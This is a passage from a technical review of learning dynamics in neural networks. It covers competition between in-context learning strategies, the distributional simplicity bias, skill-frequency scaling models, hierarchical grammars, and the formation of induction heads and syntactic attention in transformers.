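Capital letters denote the targets. Copying uses a, b and c, and the hybrid uses b, c and d, so learning either strategy helps with learning b and c. The last term penalises having both a and d. In the simulation, d had 160 entries and a had 20, which made the hybrid slower to learn. The constant μ represents the small disadvantage of copying. When μ is positive, copying appears first and then fades. When μ is zero, whichever strategy is learned faster persists.

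Singh and colleagues made copying persist to the end of training by changing the data. In the original data, the matching image in the context was usually a different drawing of the same character. They used the identical drawing instead, which made copying easier. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer, although copying had not completely faded in the ordinary version of that model.

### A rational choice of strategy?

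*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats the choice between strategies as a rational trade-off between loss and complexity. Carroll and colleagues applied the free-energy formula to their regression transformers. It describes a similar trade-off, in which simpler strategies give way to more accurate ones.

The character experiments partly fit the rational account. Copying seems to be simpler, if small weights are a fair guide to complexity, and slightly less accurate, so it should appear first and then fade. When the images match exactly, copying is no longer less accurate, so it should last because it is simpler, and it did. This experiment therefore supports both the four-vector model and the rational account.

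The plateau on copying-only data is harder to account for. Comparing only the loss and complexity of the finished strategies doesn't explain why copying develops more slowly when the competing strategy no longer works. Understanding that result requires knowing which parts the strategies share and how training builds them.

### How close this is to pretraining

Grokking experiments repeat their training data far more than language-model pretraining does, and this difference matters for the theory. Nanda and colleagues trained on the same set of about 3,800 examples for tens of thousands of epochs. Kumar and colleagues note that with an endless supply of new examples, training loss would track test loss and grokking could not occur. Pretraining on text that rarely repeats is closer to that situation, though a model may still memorise passages that recur often.

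Language also requires many abilities at once. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter there too, but with many circuits that vary widely in both. Their explanation of grokking relies on two distinct groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient. If circuits of intermediate efficiency exist, test performance could improve gradually even though the same competition is taking place.

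The fading of in-context learning may be the closer parallel, because it doesn't depend on a gap between training and test loss. Singh, Chan and colleagues also observed it with inputs built from a language model's token embeddings, although they kept the artificial labelling task. The fading was delayed by two features of natural language, many classes and a moderately skewed distribution in which a few items are common and most are rare. They suggest this may be why nobody had documented the effect in large language models by 2023. They also warn that developers could miss a gradual loss of the ability, because the training loss would keep improving.

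## Data statistics: the order of learning follows the order in the data

In Singh and colleagues' labelling task, changing only the data delayed the fading of in-context learning. Several researchers give the data a much larger role, arguing that it determines when internal structures form. In their view, networks learn frequent and simple regularities first and rare or complex ones later, but they disagree about which property of the data sets the order.

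### Means first, then covariances

Statisticians sort the regularities in data by order. The mean is a first-order statistic because it concerns one input variable at a time. Covariance is second-order because it concerns two, and higher-order statistics involve three or more. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that networks learning to classify use low-order statistics first and higher-order ones later, which they call the distributional simplicity bias.

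They derived it for a single neuron that separates two classes, by expanding its update rule in powers of the weights. At the lowest order, the weights w turn towards the difference m between the two class means. The next terms bring in the covariance matrix C within the classes:

first w ∝ m, then w ∝ C⁻¹m

Suppose the neuron has two inputs with bell-shaped noise, the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the first input has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. A neuron that uses only the means weights the inputs equally and classifies 81 percent of cases correctly. One that also uses the variances gives the noisier input a quarter of the other's weight and reaches 87 percent. In Refinetti and colleagues' data, each class filled a rectangle instead of a bell-shaped cloud, and fourth-order statistics moved the neuron closer to a perfect boundary. The boundary was a straight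 line throughout, so the neuron used more information about the data without computing a more complicated kind of function.

This calculation doesn't extend even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested deep networks with synthetic "clones" of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The crudest clone matched each class's mean and covariance but was otherwise random. An image classifier trained on this clone did as well on real photographs as one trained on real photographs, but only for about the first 50 steps of training. With images from one type of generative network, the match lasted about 1,000 steps, and with more realistic images from another type, it lasted about 2,000.

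Networks don't learn the orders one at a time, however. The generated images probably differ from the photographs even in their third- or fourth-order statistics, yet classifiers trained on them kept pace with those trained on the photographs long after those trained on the crude clone had fallen behind. Refinetti and colleagues infer that only part of each higher-order statistic matters at that stage.

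### Editing the statistics of an image

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. This shows more directly what an ordinary network relies on.

In one test, they changed the images of one class as little as possible while giving them the mean and covariance of another class. A network that relied only on these statistics would classify an airplane image edited to match the truck statistics as a truck. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned more than 40 percent of the edited images to the new class. Guessing would give 10 percent, and a network that still recognised the original objects would score close to zero.

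In the other test, the images matched a class's low-order statistics and were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier on images that matched only first-order statistics than on images that also matched second-order statistics. On most datasets, accuracy on both kinds later fell as the networks came to depend on structure that these images lacked.

For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of token sequences up to length n are equivalent to statistics up to order n. Single-token frequencies (unigrams) therefore correspond to means, and token pairs (bigrams) to second-order statistics. They generated text from each set of frequencies and measured the loss of the Pythia language models on it. The loss reached its first low point on unigram text before it did on bigram text, in both cases between steps 64 and 256. It then rose until about step 1,000 and fell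 again, apparently because the models had begun to infer the statistics of the generated text from the context. The curves were almost the same across random seeds.

Belrose and colleagues also suggest why networks learn low-order statistics first. If a network's loss is a smooth function of its input, the average loss is a sum with one term for each statistic of the data. A term of order n is divided by roughly n factorial, so at the start of training the high-order terms are very small and barely affect the gradient. This is an intuition rather than a proof, and it depends on the untrained network as well as the data.

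### Interactions among many tokens

Counting long token sequences soon becomes impractical. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built a simplified transformer whose depth limits how many tokens can interact at once. With n layers, it captures interactions among up to

2^(n−1) + 1

tokens. They trained versions with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to write clones of the stories with interactions among at most 3, 9 and 33 tokens.

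They then trained an ordinary BERT-style model on the real stories and tested it on the clones. Its loss on the three-token clone hardly changed after 10,000 steps, and on the nine-token clone it levelled off after about 30,000. On the 33-token clone, it was still falling when training ended at 100,000. A small GPT-style model learned in the same order, although its loss curve showed a single decline. The main weakness is that the researchers made the clones by repeatedly replacing words in real stories and can't rule out leftover correlations.

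An experiment on artificial data links this order to the network's layers. Trained on data with four-token interactions, a simplified three-layer transformer plateaued at the best two-token approximation and again at the best three-token one. Its last layer changed first, then the middle one, then the first. The last layer can affect the output on its own, while an earlier layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of later layers, which are small at the start. The plateaus resemble saddle-to-saddle dynamics, so the architecture and starting weights help determine the timing of learning here.

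### A bigram predictor that outlasts its stage

If language models pass through a bigram stage, the structure behind it might later disappear or remain in use. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for this structure by freezing a model's weights and learning which to keep, with the rest set to zero, so that the model predicts the next token from the current one alone. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings gave per-token losses that correlated at 0.96 with those of a true bigram model. Most of the kept weights were in MLP layers, with the largest share in the first.

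Across Pythia 1B's checkpoints, the subnetwork matched bigrams most closely at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions did. The model was evidently still improving its bigram predictor after its output had begun to reflect longer patterns. The timing of changes in a model's behaviour can therefore be misleading about when the underlying structure forms.

The subnetwork was still there at the end of training, though less compact. With 500,000 weights, the best correlation was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly reused these weights for subtler predictions. Their search can also find weaker bigram subnetworks in untrained models, so finding one does not by itself show that training built it. Ablation gives better evidence, because removing the subnetwork from a trained model badly damaged its predictions.

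### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, rank regularities by how often a network needs them. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful skills first, and the frequency of the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

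p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

Suppose each example needs one skill, and the loss on that example is 1 higher if the network lacks the skill. With α = 1, the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k². The most common skill is needed for 60.8 percent of examples, the second for 15.2 percent and the tenth for 0.6 percent. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to its frequency. If the first skill takes 100 steps, the k-th would take 100k².

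| Skills learned | Steps | Drop in loss from the latest skill | Loss still to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.608 | 0.392 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.00006 | 0.006 |

The network learns every skill in a jump, but the later jumps are far too small to see in the average loss. Learning a hundred skills takes a hundred times as long as learning ten and leaves about a tenth as much loss, so the loss is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps. For other values of α, the exponent is α/(α + 1) instead of 1/2.

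Michaud and colleagues tested the model on 500 artificial subtasks with power-law frequencies. Each subtask required computing the parity of three particular bits out of 100, and the input indicated which subtask applied. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. Since all the subtasks were equally hard, the experiment shows that frequency can set the order, but it doesn't show what happens when a common skill is harder than a rare one.

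The evidence from language models is weaker. The loss of the Pythia models fell with model size in a way that implies the kth most common skill has a frequency proportional to about 1/k^1.08. When Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, the size of the kth largest group fell as about 1/k^1.24. The uncertainty in that exponent is at least 0.2, so it is compatible with 1.08 but also with many other values. Predictions for most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of one, which would mean that most tokens depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete.

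A smooth power law is weak evidence for this account, because it can arise without power-law frequencies. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs and found power-law scaling even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure.

The timing also depends on the learner. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, where a rarer skill gets a proportionally weaker gradient. If the number of skills learned grew in proportion to the number of steps, the loss in the example would fall roughly tenfold for every tenfold increase in training. With the same data, the skills might still be learned in the same order, but the timing would be very different.

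*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quantisation model also treats skills as independent. But carrying a digit is useless to a network that can't yet add digits, however often sums occur in the data. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on language-model checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

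### Recovering a grammar from the bottom up

The random hierarchy model builds such dependencies into the data using an artificial grammar with L levels of hidden symbols. Each symbol can expand into any of m equivalent groups of s symbols on the level below, much as different phrases can express one idea. The network receives only the bottom level as input.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, first used it for classification, with the class as the top symbol. To discover that two groups are synonyms, a learner can compare how often each occurs in each class. If v is the number of symbols per level, n_c the number of classes and P the number of training examples, the real differences in these frequencies and the sampling noise have relative sizes of about

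signal: √(mv / m^L)  
noise: √(n_c mv / P)

They are equal when P = n_c m^L. With ten classes (n_c), eight synonyms (m) and three levels (L), P is 5,120 examples. Deep convolutional networks needed close to the predicted number across many settings. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 images, which includes the number modern networks need. But this range assumes three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, and nobody has measured either number.

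In this classification task, the networks learned all the levels at the same training-set size, so there was no order to explain. An order appears when the task is to predict the last token of a sequence. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, showed that the last token correlates most strongly with the tokens that share its immediate parent symbol, and more weakly with those related to it only higher up the tree. A small training set hides the weaker correlations in noise. Those that reveal level ℓ become detectable at about

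P_ℓ ∝ v m^(2ℓ−1)

examples, so each further level needs m² times as much data. The table applies their formulas, without a constant factor in the number of examples, to a grammar with 32 symbols per level, eight synonyms and groups of two.

| Levels recovered | Preceding tokens used | Training examples | Average number of possible last tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 256 | 8.7 |
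| 2 | 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1,048,576 | 1.7 |

The test loss of transformers trained on this grammar fell in steps near the predicted sizes. Cagnetta and Wyart also trained transformers on Shakespeare and Wikipedia. With a short context window, the loss stopped improving beyond a certain amount of data, which they could estimate from the correlations between tokens.

These thresholds are training-set sizes, with a separate network trained at each size, so they don't establish that one network recovers the levels in the same order during a single run. The later paper *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) extends the theory to a broader class of grammars. It states that the theory rests on a proposed algorithm because a mathematical description of gradient descent in deep networks is still out of reach.

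### When a complex feature pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also tie the order to the amount of data, but treat learning as compression. To send someone N labels, one can send a predictor and then the corrections it needs. A network should prefer the predictor with the lowest total cost:

total bits = bits to describe the predictor + N × average bits to correct each label

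Suppose a predictor based on colour takes 200 bits to describe and another 0.6 bits per label to correct its errors, while one based on shape takes 2,000 bits and 0.3 per label. The colour predictor needs fewer bits in total up to 6,000 examples, and the shape predictor needs fewer after that. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 800 bits for colour and 2,300 for shape; with 10,000, they are 6,200 and 5,000. The free-energy formula describes a similar trade-off, except that its penalty for complexity grows with the logarithm of the number of examples.

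Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to tell small digits from large ones. When colour was an easy but less reliable clue than shape, networks relied on colour with little data and on shape with more. In another version, small watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but the network had to memorise many patterns to use them. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and on watermarks with more. The extra data made these networks worse at recognising digits without the helpful watermarks.

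Across the settings the researchers tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks changed over gradually where the theory predicts a sharp switch. The result is a little less impressive because the researchers measured a feature's complexity by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative, then adding up the extra loss before the network had learned it. A feature therefore counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The theory predicts how features compete from how quickly networks learn each one alone, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

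### Does the order come from the data or the learner?

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and have no preference for simplicity itself. Simple patterns would then be favoured only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes them frequent. Experiments on photographs and stories can't settle this, because the simple patterns in them are also the frequent ones.

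Artificial data can partly separate these factors. The parity subtasks differed only in frequency, and frequency determined the order in which networks learned them. Marty and colleagues made the watermark feature more complex by adding patterns, and networks switched to it later. They also made colour a less reliable clue, and networks abandoned it sooner. Complexity therefore matters in addition to how much a pattern helps, at least for this task.

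The random hierarchy model gives the clearest evidence that the data and the learner both contribute. Deep networks in the rich regime needed about n_c m^L examples. On the same data, two-layer networks and deep networks in the lazy regime needed a number that grows exponentially with the length of the input. But when Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy and removed the correlations between low-level features and classes, deep networks no longer had an easy first step towards learning it. They did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs.

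It is less clear which part of the learner creates the bias. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that training begins with an essentially linear classifier but did not establish why. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in a network already trained on another large image collection, whose weights were large and strongly correlated when the new training began. The bias may therefore not depend on small random weights, even though the single-neuron derivation expands around zero.

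If frequency and difficulty both affect learning time, they can offset each other. Under the "leap" conjecture described earlier, a pattern that requires finding three of 100 inputs together takes about a hundred times as long to learn as one whose inputs can be found one at a time. If learning time is also inversely proportional to frequency, a network would learn both patterns at the same time only if the harder one were about a hundred times as common. Researchers could test Biderman and colleagues' suggestion directly by making complex patterns common and simple ones rare, then varying the ratio until the order of learning reversed.

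## Is formation sudden or gradual?

Induction heads are the best test case because researchers have followed their formation in both full-scale language models and tiny transformers trained on artificial data. The heads appear within a short stretch of training and leave a visible bump in the loss. But parts of the same circuit develop smoothly when researchers isolate them, so whether the change looks sudden depends largely on what they measure.

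### Two heads and four tokens

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A and must predict the next one. An induction circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. At every position, the head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before and copies its identity into the residual stream:

| Position | Token | Information added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None |
| 2 | B | Previous token was A |
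| 3 | C | Previous token was B |
| 4 | A | Previous token was C |

At position 4, the second head, called the induction head, uses the current token, A, as its query. Its keys come from the last column, so the best match is position 2. The head attends to that position and copies the token there, B, to the output. Because the circuit compares tokens instead of storing particular pairs, it also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

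*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior, regardless of mechanism. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and make the model more likely to predict it.

### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points in training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, and then remained near 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

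Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss also fell faster for a while, which produced the only bump in a curve that otherwise flattened steadily. One-layer models, which can't build the two-head circuit, showed none of these changes. The window was short compared with the full training run, coming 1 to 2 percent of the way through for large models, but it lasted as long as all the training before it.

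The changes in individual predictions fit what the circuit does. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone can't show that induction heads cause the improvement. Models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make many other circuits possible too. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single head could do the matching. They mixed each position's key k_j with the key of the previous position:

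k_j′ = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues grade their strongest evidence as follows:

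| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its full-scale models. In a model with 13 billion weights, it identifies heads that copied random sequences and also matched words across languages, which makes it plausible that induction heads play a larger role in in-context learning. The large models had only about 15 checkpoints, too few to show the shape of a rapid change. None of these experiments explains why the induction circuit forms when it does.

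### Smooth parts and a sharp whole

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigates what makes the change sharp by controlling parts of the circuit throughout training. A two-layer transformer was given two labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a third image of one of those characters. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to copy the right one from the context. It first learned to choose between the two labels in the context, which gave 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose quickly to 99.99 percent.

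Several second-layer heads became induction heads, and their effects added up. The strongest head alone reached about 98 percent accuracy, and the others together did too without it. This redundancy doesn't explain the sharp drop in the loss. When the researchers trained models with only one active second-layer head, the loss still plateaued and then dropped, but it dropped later, which shows that the extra heads made learning faster.

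Singh and colleagues attribute the sharpness to three parts that depend on one another: the first layer's copying of the previous item, the matching in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. They illustrate this with a model that learns a product of three vectors. With single numbers instead, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient flow gives

da/dt = (1 − abc) bc

The strength of the circuit is the product abc, so each part gets almost no gradient while the others are small, as in the two-weight network. In the table below, each part still to be learned starts at 0.1, and the others stay at their final value of 1.

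| Parts still to learn | Time to reach half strength | Strength at half that time |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 9.1 | 0.6% |
| Two | 2.3 | 9% |
| One | 0.6 | 33% |

When there is only one part to learn, progress is fastest at the start and there is no plateau, but when there are three, almost nothing seems to happen for half the time it takes to learn them.

The transformer behaved similarly. Supplying a perfect previous-item attention pattern from the start barely changed the shape of the loss curve. Supplying the first layer's full contribution shortened the drop from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. The loss fell smoothly from the start when only label copying was left to learn, and almost smoothly when only the second-layer matching was left.

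Separating the parts also explained why two changes to the data delayed the drop. Adding more characters slowed the matching, and adding more labels slowed the copying.

### Simpler predictors along the way

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied what a model does during the plateau. They generated sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context.

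Suppose there are two possible tokens and the context is A B A B A B A. Three strategies give different answers:

| Strategy | Information used | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 0.50 |
| Unigram | How often each token has occurred | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Bigram | What followed earlier As | (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.80 |

The bigram estimate adds one to each count because all transition probabilities are equally likely before any tokens are seen. A head that computes this estimate is a statistical version of an induction head, since it combines all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token instead of copying just one.

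The transformers went through the three strategies in this order. They stayed near the unigram solution for a long time before the loss dropped again. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token. On data where the next token depended on the previous two, the transformers went through four stages, ending with a trigram predictor.

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) offer a reason for the pauses. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, predictors that use too few previous tokens are near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient almost vanishes. The gradient for each weight is the average of the prediction error times the output's sensitivity to that weight. In a bigram predictor trained on trigram data, the heads that would fetch older tokens are switched off, so this sensitivity depends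 only on the latest token. The predictions are correct on average given that token, so the errors cancel.

The cancellation is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. Still, the plateaus in Varre and colleagues' experiments matched the losses of these simpler predictors. The theorem explains why training would slow down at such a point, but not how training gets there or how long it stays. The researchers suggest that curvature or noise eventually lets training escape, but they leave the analysis to future work.

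### Five explanations of the same event

All five theories can accommodate the formation of an induction head, but they differ in their other predictions. The table applies each theory to the Markov-chain task, which most of them were not designed for.

| Theory | Why the bigram solution replaces the unigram one | A more distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Computational mechanics | An ideal predictor needs the transition counts | After an A, activations also encode what tends to follow B |
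| Singular learning theory | More data make its accuracy outweigh its complexity | The posterior switches at a particular number of examples |
| Gradient-descent dynamics | Its parts slowly strengthen one another | Supplying all but one part removes the plateau |
| Competition | It overtakes a simpler rival | Removing the rival speeds up learning |
| Data statistics | Pair frequencies are a higher-order pattern | The order of the statistics sets the order of learning |

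The explanation based on gradient-descent dynamics has the most direct support, because Singh and colleagues removed the plateau in the way it predicts. Their task differed from the Markov-chain task, but it required the same kind of circuit.

An experiment by Edelman and colleagues also supports the competition account. When they changed the chains so that single-token frequencies carried no useful information, the models learned much faster, had no long plateau, and did better even on the original chains. But the change also affected the gradients. They calculated that, in a simplified model, ordinary chains initially push the first layer strongly towards attending to the current token, when it needs to attend to the previous one. The altered chains don't produce this strong push. The faster learning could therefore come from removing the competing solution, from a better early gradient,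 or from both, though these may not be separate causes.

The statistics of the data correctly predict that networks learn unigrams before bigrams, but they can't explain every detail. Varre and colleagues note that in their trigram data, the latest token is no more important than the one before it. Yet both first-layer heads in their experiment first learned to attend to the latest token, and one later switched to the earlier token. Something about the architecture or training must have contributed to this order.

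The evidence for singular learning theory is less direct. In the small language model that Timaeus studied, the LLC rose as induction heads formed, as the theory would suggest. But it had fallen just before, while previous-token heads were forming. A more direct test would be to sample the posterior at different numbers of training examples, as researchers did for the network whose solutions are polygons.

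A more unusual problem for computational mechanics is that trained transformers might predict almost perfectly without holding the full belief state at each position. A predictor that tracks the full belief state must remember what follows B even when the current token is A, because a B may come later. A transformer can instead look back at the earlier tokens when the B comes. At an A, the circuit that Edelman and colleagues constructed by hand collects only what followed earlier As. A linear probe at A for counts of what followed other tokens would be a good test of whether trained models do the same.

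### Jumps that come from the metric

The best-known challenge to the idea that learning is sudden came from a debate about model size. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities" that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls this claim the "mirage" hypothesis.

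For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token has the same independent probability of being right, the score is that probability to the tenth power:

| Probability for each token | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
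| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

When a model is scored on exact answers, steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden late jump, because the probability of getting the whole answer right is the product of the probabilities of getting each token right. The circuit in Singh and colleagues' model also depends on a product, but that multiplication happens inside the network and affects the gradients. A smoother metric would therefore remove the jump in exact answers but not the plateau in their model's loss.

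Internal measurements can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose an induction head attends over 500 positions, and its match score for the correct one rises steadily while the others stay at zero. Attention passes these scores through an exponential, so at scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the correct position receives 0.2, 4, 45 and 94 percent of the attention.

Some jumps remain when performance is measured with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is good evidence against the claim that thresholds in the metric create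 every jump. It is weaker evidence that formation is sudden, because the loss often falls slowly, so a sharp bend in a plot of performance against loss can be spread over a long period of training.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including vocabulary use and word length, jump at the same time during training. A change in vocabulary will usually change word length too, so the jumps in these measures aren't independent confirmations. The paper also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some discontinuities could be real and encouraged researchers to look inside the models.

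### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* examined the internal structure of BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words in a sentence, and then altered that structure. In many models of this kind, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The researchers called this specialisation syntactic attention structure and measured it by how well the heads' attention matched the grammatical structure of sentences.

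The match rose abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Performance on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, began to improve sharply soon afterwards. The jumps also appeared with continuous metrics, and in plots of progress against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps.

The researchers then trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. They also tried rewarding such attention, and applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps. The results after 100,000 steps were:

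| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the researchers applied the penalty throughout training, the sharp improvement in grammar didn't appear. They conclude that the specialised attention is necessary for that improvement. This is much better evidence than the order of the two jumps, but the penalty also discourages heads from reading words that matter for the prediction, so it could harm grammar even if the model didn't need heads to specialise.

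The models also showed signs of competition between syntactic structure and an alternative strategy. Under the penalty, the loss dropped early, at about 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to the alternative strategy. If they lifted the penalty before this drop, the syntactic structure could still form, sometimes sooner than usual. If they waited much longer, the abrupt rise in syntactic structure no longer occurred. Lifting the penalty during the drop produced the worst models. The advantage of a brief penalty faded with longer training.

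In BERT, an internal structure formed suddenly, and a capability improved suddenly soon after. But in grokking on modular addition, the general circuit strengthened gradually for thousands of epochs before test performance jumped. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore follow either a sudden or a gradual internal change.

### Abrupt changes under a smooth loss

The opposite problem is that an average can hide real jumps. As described earlier, Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for them by splitting each example's loss change by direction in weight space, with a method they call POLCA. To a first approximation, the contribution of direction b is

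(b · ∇L) × (b · Δθ)

where ∇L is the gradient of the example's loss and Δθ is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. The researchers chose directions in which the average loss curved most strongly, and added a correction for the curvature. They then grouped examples whose loss along a given direction changed at similar times.

In the 9-million-weight model trained on three-digit addition, examples that involve carrying made up at most 51 percent of any group based on ordinary loss, but 97 percent of one POLCA group. About 36 percent of the POLCA groups changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups such as places where "to" or "from" comes next.

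The groups show that skills develop differently during training, but it is less clear that the model learns each skill abruptly. An example's loss could fall by 0.6 along one direction while rising by 0.5 along another, so that its prediction hardly improved. In the Wikipedia model, the contributions along particular directions changed suddenly while each example's total loss changed smoothly. The result also depends on the choice of directions, and for each direction the researchers kept only examples whose loss fell overall along it.

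The method for dating a breakthrough has a limitation as well. Both Kangaslahti and colleagues and *Sudden Drops in the Loss* pick the time at which a curve's slope changes most:

t* = argmax over t of [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This formula returns a time for any curve, including one that bends gently, so it can date a change known to be abrupt but can't show that the change is abrupt. To show that, researchers need to compare the size of the bend with what a smooth curve and ordinary noise would produce.

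### Disagreements that remain

Part of the dispute arises because researchers are measuring different things. Olsson and colleagues saw a rapid change in the loss of whole models, while Singh and colleagues saw smooth learning in parts of a circuit when the other parts were already in place. The second result explains the first. The power-law refinement of belief geometry doesn't conflict with either result, because it concerns how accurate a representation becomes over millions of steps. A smooth average loss is also consistent with the discrete skills in the quantisation model.

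The cause of the plateaus is still in dispute. Researchers could test the explanations by combining the two interventions on the Markov-chain task, training models with and without a ready-made first layer on chains where single-token frequencies are either useful or useless. If the plateau exists only because the parts of the circuit depend on one another to form, supplying all but one of them should remove it on both kinds of chain. If the unigram solution also slows the circuit's formation, some delay should remain on chains where single-token frequencies are useful.

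Testing singular learning theory would require a different change to the data, one that makes the bigram solution more complex without changing its accuracy or the gradients near the unigram plateau. The free-energy formula would then predict a later switch, while a theory based only on those gradients would predict that the network takes just as long to leave the plateau as before. Such a change may be hard to design because complexity and gradients both depend on the same loss.

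For large language models, it would help to start with a simpler experiment that saves hundreds of checkpoints between the 2 billionth and 6 billionth training token, in several runs with different random seeds, and separately measures match scores, attention patterns and loss on repeated text. If the match scores rose steadily while the attention jumped, the exponential in attention would account for much of the suddenness. If the scores stayed flat and then accelerated together, the circuit's parts would more likely be driving one another's growth, as they do in the small models.

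## Does the data fix the structure, or does the path of training?

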